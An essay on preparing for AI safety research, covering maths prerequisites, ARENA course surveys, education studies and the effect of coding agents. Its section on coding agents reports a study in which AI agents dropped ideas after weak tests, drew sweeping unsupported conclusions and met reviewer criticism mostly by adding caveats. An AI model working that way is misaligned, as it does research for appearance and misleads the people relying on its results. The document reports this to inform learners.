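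One commenter replied that people who mostly consume get no practice at producing research and don't find out whether it suits them. The commenter had met students who were extremely good at absorbing material but lost when they had to study a problem nobody had written about. Doctoral students can also drift from their original purpose. In a discussion of Wentworth's post on independent research, a seventh-year PhD student warned against ending up with a thesis unlikely to be of any use for alignment. Another commenter agreed, saying that much of the relevant material is taught only at graduate level but that finishing the degree adds little.

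Critch's advice doesn't really conflict with early projects, because a mini-project is the kind of production he allows and doesn't tempt anyone to exaggerate its importance. It conflicts with the one-month limit only if students take "consume" to mean courses and reading.

### How much mathematics each kind of work uses

A researcher who does empirical machine learning for AI safety wrote that they were told to learn linear algebra first, but almost never use 90% of what they learned. They think the essential part is a very good intuition for the dot product, which multiplies two lists of numbers entry by entry and adds up the results. For example, (1, 2) · (3, 4) = 3 + 8 = 11. Multiplying matrices means doing many dot products at once. People also need to know that matrix multiplication is associative, meaning (AB)C = A(BC). The researcher has seen bright people who couldn't multiply matrices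 learn these basics from a good tutor in an hour or two.

The researcher more often uses basic statistics and probability, some information theory, an intuition for high-dimensional spaces, and the chain rule from calculus, which backpropagation relies on. They rarely use eigenvectors or determinants, which they say matter mainly in special areas such as singular learning theory.

Statistics matters because beginners have to judge whether a result could be due to chance. Suppose a model answers 60 of 100 questions correctly. The standard error of that score is √(0.6 × 0.4 / 100), or about 4.9 percentage points, so a second model that scores 65% may not be any better. Halving the standard error takes four times as many questions.

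One person who replied to the post agreed with most of it, but suggested that people who rarely use eigenvectors may be held back by not understanding them well enough. Another partly disagreed, arguing that good empirical researchers often rely on informal ideas that come from mathematical intuition. A third found the post intuitively right and said that a passable knowledge of mathematics had not held them back much, but wondered what they might be missing. That is hard to know because, as Wentworth says, people can't easily tell when a method they don't know would have helped.

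Published lists of minimum prerequisites agree more on subjects than on depth. In their 2022 list of traps, Akash and Larsen recommend learning linear algebra, probability, basic machine learning and multivariable differentiation very well, and picking up anything else as it comes up. Skycak also lists linear algebra, probability and multivariable calculus, and specifically includes eigenvectors, matrix factorisations and Bayesian inference. Nanda's month-long course includes one such factorisation, the singular value decomposition, so it covers more linear algebra than the researcher's essentials. For a beginner in empirical research, a reasonable compromise is to learn what eigenvectors and factorisations mean but leave the harder theory until a project needs it.

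Engineers probably need less mathematics. *Levelling Up in AI Safety Research Engineering* explains that software now calculates derivatives automatically, so people can train networks without knowing much about the underlying calculations. Readers who find the mathematics very interesting may be better suited to theoretical work.

But engineers need to know more about software. *How to be an AI safety research engineer* lists Python, PyTorch and Git, which tracks changes to code. It treats linear algebra as essential and calls for some probability and calculus. It estimates that upskilling and finding a job will take about a year, depending on the reader's background. That isn't directly comparable with Nanda's month, because it includes the job search and the goal is employment, not a first project.

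| Kind of work | What to learn | How long it takes |
|---|---|---|
| Empirical interpretability | Nanda: vectors and matrices, a transformer written from scratch, one software library and four core techniques | Nanda: at most a month, or about 200 hours, before the first mini-project |
| Engineering at a large lab | *How to be an AI safety research engineer*, on such jobs in general: Python, PyTorch, Git, linear algebra, some probability and calculus. Nanda: experience of large shared codebases | No figure for large labs. About a year for AI safety engineering in general, including the job search. Nanda: far longer than a month |
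| Theoretical work | *Study Guide*: as many topics as possible, each tried out on hard problems. The guide's critic: linear algebra, basic probability and algorithms, then whatever turns out to be missing | No figure for background study. The critic suggests half a PhD as one way to learn research |

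## What training programmes and studies of learning show

Nanda and Wentworth argue mainly from their own experience and that of people they have taught. Some broader evidence comes from ARENA's published surveys of the 110 participants in its four runs in 2025 and 2026, and from education research on whether students learn more when they attempt a problem before or after someone explains it. None of this evidence compares a month of study with a year, but it does test some of the assumptions on each side.

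### From exercises to research at ARENA

On one day of ARENA, participants write a transformer from scratch, and on another they rebuild the core of PyTorch, including backpropagation. The exercises come with automatic tests and usually supply the hyperparameters, the settings that control how a model learns, such as the size of each training step. Researchers have to choose these settings themselves and work out whether a bad choice explains a bad result.

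The course becomes more open-ended as it goes on. According to ARENA's announcement of the seventh run (2025), participants in the interpretability chapter finish some core exercises and then choose from a large set of others. In the last week they pick a research paper, replicate its results and extend them if they can. One sample exercise works through a paper on how GPT-2 completes a sentence like "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". For a final project, a participant might use the same method to study how the model does a different task.

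This is close to what Nanda recommends. Full-time participants do four weeks of exercises and then start a project based on a published paper, so they stay within his one-month limit. People who study the same material at home are much more likely to exceed it. When ARENA asked participants how long the exercises would have taken them alone, the average estimate was between nine and eleven weeks in every run.

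| Run | Participants | Applications | Estimated time to learn the material alone | Self-rated interpretability skill, before and after | Thought the course was too short |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARENA 5.0, spring 2025 | 28 | about 350 | 9.3 weeks | 3.4 to 6.1 out of 10 | 2 |
| ARENA 6.0, autumn 2025 | 27 | about 280 | 10.8 weeks | 3.7 to 6.1 | 8 |
| ARENA 7.0, winter 2026 | 29 | about 370 | 9.4 weeks | 3.7 to 7.0 | 5 |
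| ARENA 8.0, summer 2026 | 26 | 571 | 9.6 weeks | 3.7 to 6.4 | 6 |

These are guesses about something the participants didn't do, and they may be too optimistic. One participant in the eighth run told ARENA that the course hadn't taught them the material much faster than they could have taught themselves, and that its main benefit was "the structure and motivation for it to actually happen". Another doubted they would have learned even 10% of it alone.

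*How to work through the ARENA program on your own*, written by an ARENA graduate, suggests an early test of whether self-study is working. Learners do enough of the prerequisites to move on, then the day on image-recognition networks and the day on transformers, noting how long each takes. If those days go badly, they can apply to the in-person course before spending months on the rest of the material.

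### The proposal to replace the exercises with sprints

*A Proposal for a Better ARENA*, written by a MATS research manager who had taken ARENA and taught on it, argues that the exercises teach the wrong skills. It says the field is short of people who can design experiments, set up infrastructure and decide what to try next, and that small exercises with a single correct answer give no practice in any of these.

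The manager would replace them with four one-week research sprints. The first three would be on interpretability, evaluations and training models with deliberate flaws for researchers to study. In the fourth, participants would choose a topic or contribute to open-source software. An optional week beforehand would cover practical skills such as estimating an experiment's computing needs and writing code with a language model. Applicants would study ARENA's exercise notebooks in advance and take a test on them. Fellows from programmes such as MATS would mentor each sprint.

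Commenters mostly liked the sprints but objected to making the notebooks a prerequisite. One calculated that someone who did a notebook every two weeks would need most of a year to qualify. The manager replied that people can get most of the value from parts of some notebooks. The manager had seen only two of the five long interpretability notebooks as a participant, but later helped students with all five after skimming the beginning of each.

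Another commenter expected participants to arrive rusty and spend much of each week reviewing, so organisers would have to offer very specific projects of 20 to 30 hours, with clear goals and teaching assistants to help with technical problems. The manager thought ARENA's participants could already cope with a sprint, because many had done AI safety research before the course. That may be true of the people ARENA admits, but it is little evidence of how a beginner at home would cope.

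JamesH, who helps run ARENA, replied that he expected four weeks of sprints to be more effective than the current course for people who already knew the material. But he thought few would manage to learn it first, because people generally struggle to work through the notebooks alone. He also pointed out that newcomers can already choose from many research programmes, while relatively few programmes teach the skills needed for them.

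The two agree that research practice is the better use of time once someone has the basics, but not on whether people can get the basics without a course. JamesH doesn't recommend ARENA to everyone. When someone asked about an acquaintance who seemed able to learn interpretability alone, JamesH replied that there were probably better ways for that person to improve at it than taking ARENA.

### Did the exercises help with research?

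One commenter who had completed both ARENA and MATS thought the programmes had helped very little. They enjoyed the course, but said that solving its exercises had not made them much better at research, and that most of the really valuable material would fit into a week. They knew excellent interpretability researchers who had never done anything like the notebooks. The commenter most valued the confidence to pursue research, the validation of getting in and the people they met.

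Other participants' answers were mixed. When ARENA asked people in its sixth run for the most valuable thing they had gained, their answers included 14 mentions of personal connections, 13 of confidence and 11 of machine learning skills. In the eighth run, skills came first with 18 mentions, and confidence had only five.

The manager went further and argued that ARENA mainly works as a signal, picking out people who were already promising and giving other programmes a reason to admit them. The manager cited ARBOx, a two-week Oxford bootcamp that compresses ARENA's curriculum, as evidence. At least four ARBOx graduates had gone on to selective fellowships, and the manager suspected they would have had a very good chance of getting in without the bootcamp.

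Lester, who is president of the Oxford AI Safety Initiative and has helped run ARBOx, called this incomplete at best. Participants rated ARBOx 9.15 out of 10 on average for helping them develop technical skills, and much lower for its value as a signal. Of 19 people who answered a survey about its second run, 14 were happy with the length and five wanted it longer. Lester thought much of the value came from confidence, motivation and a sense of direction, which may be why two weeks is enough to help.

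These surveys can't settle the argument, partly because people may misjudge where they started. Suppose someone rates their skill at 4 before the course and 6 after it, but by then realises that they had really started at 2. The survey records a gain of two points when the real gain was four. Some participants in the sixth run told ARENA that this had happened to them. In the seventh run, ARENA asked everyone how accurate their first rating had been, and roughly equal numbers said it was too high, too low and about right.

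Selective admission is a bigger problem. Suppose 45 of the 100 people admitted to a course become researchers, but 40 would have done so anyway. The course can report a 45% success rate, although it changed the outcome for only five people. This is a concern at ARENA. Eight people in the fifth run had full-time AI safety work or doctoral places lined up when the course ended, but ARENA notes that most had those offers before it began. All six confirmed job offers in the eighth run also came before the course.

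JamesH said that ARENA's unpublished work on borderline applicants found that attending made a difference. This is a better comparison, because people just above and just below the cut-off should be fairly similar. But he acknowledged that the difference could come from the signal of having attended rather than from the teaching. To find out whether exercises or sprints work better, someone would have to randomly assign similar applicants to one or the other, then have researchers judge their later projects without knowing which they had done.

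### Feeling ready and being ready

Self-ratings would be more useful if people could tell how much they had learned. Deslauriers and colleagues (2019) tested this in *Measuring Actual Learning Versus Feeling of Learning in Response to Being Actively Engaged in the Classroom*, with 149 students in introductory physics at Harvard. Late in the term, they randomly divided the students into two groups for two classes, one on objects in balance and one on fluids. In each class, one group heard a polished lecture while the other worked on problems together before the instructor explained the answers. The groups swapped methods for the second class. Both groups got the same handouts and took a test after each class.

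Students who worked on the problems scored 0.46 standard deviations higher on the tests than those who heard the lecture. If scores follow a bell curve, the average student in that group would beat about 68% of the lecture group. Yet they rated their own learning about half a standard deviation lower. The researchers think students took the effort of working on problems as a sign that they weren't learning, and the smoothness of the lecture as a sign that they were.

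This is a problem for anyone who plans to start research when they feel ready. A clear video course may make them feel more prepared than a frustrating attempt at an experiment, even if they learned more from the experiment. But the study doesn't count against ARENA, where people spend most of the day solving problems. It covered two classes and tested students on what they had just studied, but didn't ask them whether they were ready to do research.

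People's sense of how much they have learned is sometimes accurate. In an experiment by Shen and Tamkin (*How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, 2026), programmers who worked without an AI assistant felt they had learned more than those who had one, and they also scored higher on a quiz. Since this sense can be right or wrong, it seems safer to rely on a task that someone can clearly pass or fail.

### Whether to start with the problem or the explanation

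Wentworth's supporters and Nanda's could both cite well-known research on teaching. Kirschner, Sweller and Clark (2006), in *Why Minimal Guidance During Instruction Does Not Work*, argue that beginners learn badly when teachers leave them to discover things for themselves. People can keep only a few new items in mind at once. A beginner searching for a solution uses most of that capacity on the search and has little left for learning the general method.

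In experiments on algebra, students who studied worked examples, which show every step of a solution, did better afterwards than students who spent the time solving similar problems. The advantage shrinks as people learn more and can eventually reverse, because experts gain little from an explanation of what they already know.

They also argue that the way experts work in a field isn't necessarily a good way to learn it, which directly challenges the idea of learning research by doing research. A scientist draws on years of knowledge when running an open-ended investigation, and a beginner doesn't gain that knowledge just by copying the activity.

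*When Problem Solving Followed by Instruction Works* (Sinha and Kapur, 2021) is more encouraging for people who want to start with a problem. It combined 166 comparisons, from 53 studies, between students who tried a problem before being taught how to solve it and students who were taught first. On average, those who began with the problem did 0.36 standard deviations better on measures of understanding and of applying ideas to new problems. The advantage rose to as much as 0.58 when teachers closely followed a method called productive failure, in which students produce several attempts of their own and the teacher then builds the lesson around them. Younger schoolchildren, however, did better with instruction first.

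These findings conflict less than they seem to. Kirschner and colleagues object to leaving out instruction, whereas Sinha and Kapur's students all received it, but at different times. Neither supports having a beginner explore a problem without ever explaining it to them.

It's unclear how much of this applies to AI safety. The students were learning things their teachers already knew, and most studies tested them within days or weeks. In research, nobody can explain the right answer afterwards, and choosing the question is much of the difficulty. These studies are better evidence about how to learn the basics than about how to become a good researcher.

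A beginner's first project can come fairly close to the classroom version, though. Someone who repeats a published result, as Nanda suggests, can make an attempt before reading the methods section closely and then compare it with the published method. The graduate who wrote about studying ARENA alone similarly advises learners to attempt the important exercises without the solution and, if they get stuck, to look up only the missing piece and finish the rest themselves.

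The classroom studies compare ways of teaching a particular topic, so they can't show whether someone should study fifteen extra subjects from Wentworth's long list. They do support his habit of keeping hard problems in mind while he reads, because a student who has already struggled with a problem can more easily see what a new method is for.

### What coding agents change

AI agents can now write much of the code that beginners used to spend months learning to write. Whether beginners can skip those months depends on how well agents do the rest of the research and on what people fail to learn when agents write the code for them.

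In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave AI agents the central questions of two unpublished papers. One paper was about controlling the personas that language models adopt, and the other was about detecting when new data differs from a model's training data. Each agent had six days, $3,000 of credit for the underlying model, further credit for computing and full access to the web. The researchers who wrote the two papers then reviewed what the agents wrote.

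The agents did all the engineering. They repaired crashing machines, ran hundreds of experiments and produced complete papers. People stepped in only for practical matters, such as fixing a bug in the software that ran the agents, extending the deadline and asking for clearer writing. Kirgis and colleagues had surveyed experts beforehand, and most expected the agents to get stuck on errors they couldn't fix.

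But the authors rejected both papers, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents began with sensible ideas but dropped them after weak tests on small or artificial datasets. One planned to spend about 42 hours exploring three methods. It got some positive results from the first, ignored the other two and stopped after five hours. The other agent tried a handful of signals from inside a model, found that none worked and concluded that no such signal would, which a reviewer called "a huge leap". AI reviewers pointed out many of the same flaws during the work, but the agents mostly responded by adding caveats.

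People have little chance to make these kinds of mistakes in ARENA's exercises, which supports the MATS manager's case for sprints. However, the study was small, and the reviewers knew that an AI had written the papers. They might also have preferred their own approach to the question. The standard was high, since both questions came from papers submitted to a leading conference. The main runs used Claude Opus 4.8. A repeat of one project with GPT-5.6 Sol went wrong in similar ways, and the researchers plan to test newer models.

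Agents do better by the lower standard of workshops, which are smaller meetings, often attached to a conference, that usually accept less developed work. *Three Machine Learning Publication Venues for the Research Agent Era* (Raffel, 2026) reports that a coding agent given a few starting papers and a generic outline of the research process can produce a plausible workshop paper in a few hours. A beginner's workshop paper is therefore weaker evidence of skill than it used to be, unless the beginner can explain and defend the choices behind it.

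Shen and Tamkin's experiment shows a downside of having AI write the code. They asked 52 programmers who had never used Trio, a Python library for running several operations at once, to complete two short tasks with it. Half could use an AI assistant based on GPT-4o that was able to write the whole solution. Everyone then took a quiz without AI.

The group with the assistant scored an average of 4.15 points lower, out of 27. The gap was widest on questions about finding errors, perhaps because people without the assistant had run into more errors and had to fix them. People with the assistant weren't significantly faster on average, although all of them finished the second task, while four of the 26 people without it ran out of time. More than half of the participants had been coding for at least seven years, although The Next Web's *Never-skilling* describes them as mostly junior. The assistant's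 users scored lower at every level of experience.

How people used the assistant seemed to matter a great deal. Shen and Tamkin watched the screen recordings and sorted its users into six groups:

| How they used the assistant | People | Average time | Average quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write the code, then asked questions until they understood it | 2 | 24 minutes | 86% |
| Asked for code and an explanation together | 3 | 24 minutes | 68% |
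| Asked only about concepts and fixed errors themselves | 7 | 22 minutes | 65% |
| Had it write everything | 4 | 19.5 minutes | 39% |
| Asked questions at first, then had it write everything | 4 | 22 minutes | 35% |
| Repeatedly asked it to fix or check their code | 4 | 31 minutes | 24% |

The groups are tiny, and people chose their own approach, so the more curious or capable ones may have asked better questions. The quiz also came straight after the task, so nobody knows how the groups would have compared after a month of real work. Shen and Tamkin suspect the loss is larger with agents that write code on their own, because people don't have to think about what to ask.

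Nanda's advice to write the code yourself when the aim is to learn may also be hard to follow. In the first pilot study, 35% of the people who weren't supposed to use AI did so anyway.

Beginners can still leave some of the coding to AI. The commenter who had completed ARENA and MATS thought agents could take over many of the details that fill the notebooks. A reply to the self-study guide suggested a more careful split, in which a language model writes the code for plotting and logging training progress while learners write the code that matters. A beginner who wants to understand attention should implement it themselves at least once, but they lose little if an agent draws the graphs.

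Courses have been slower to teach people how to work with agents. This was among the topics participants requested most in ARENA's eighth run. The agents' mistakes in the study by Kirgis and colleagues suggest that such a lesson should teach people to check whether an experiment was large enough to justify its conclusion and whether the agent gave up on an idea too soon.
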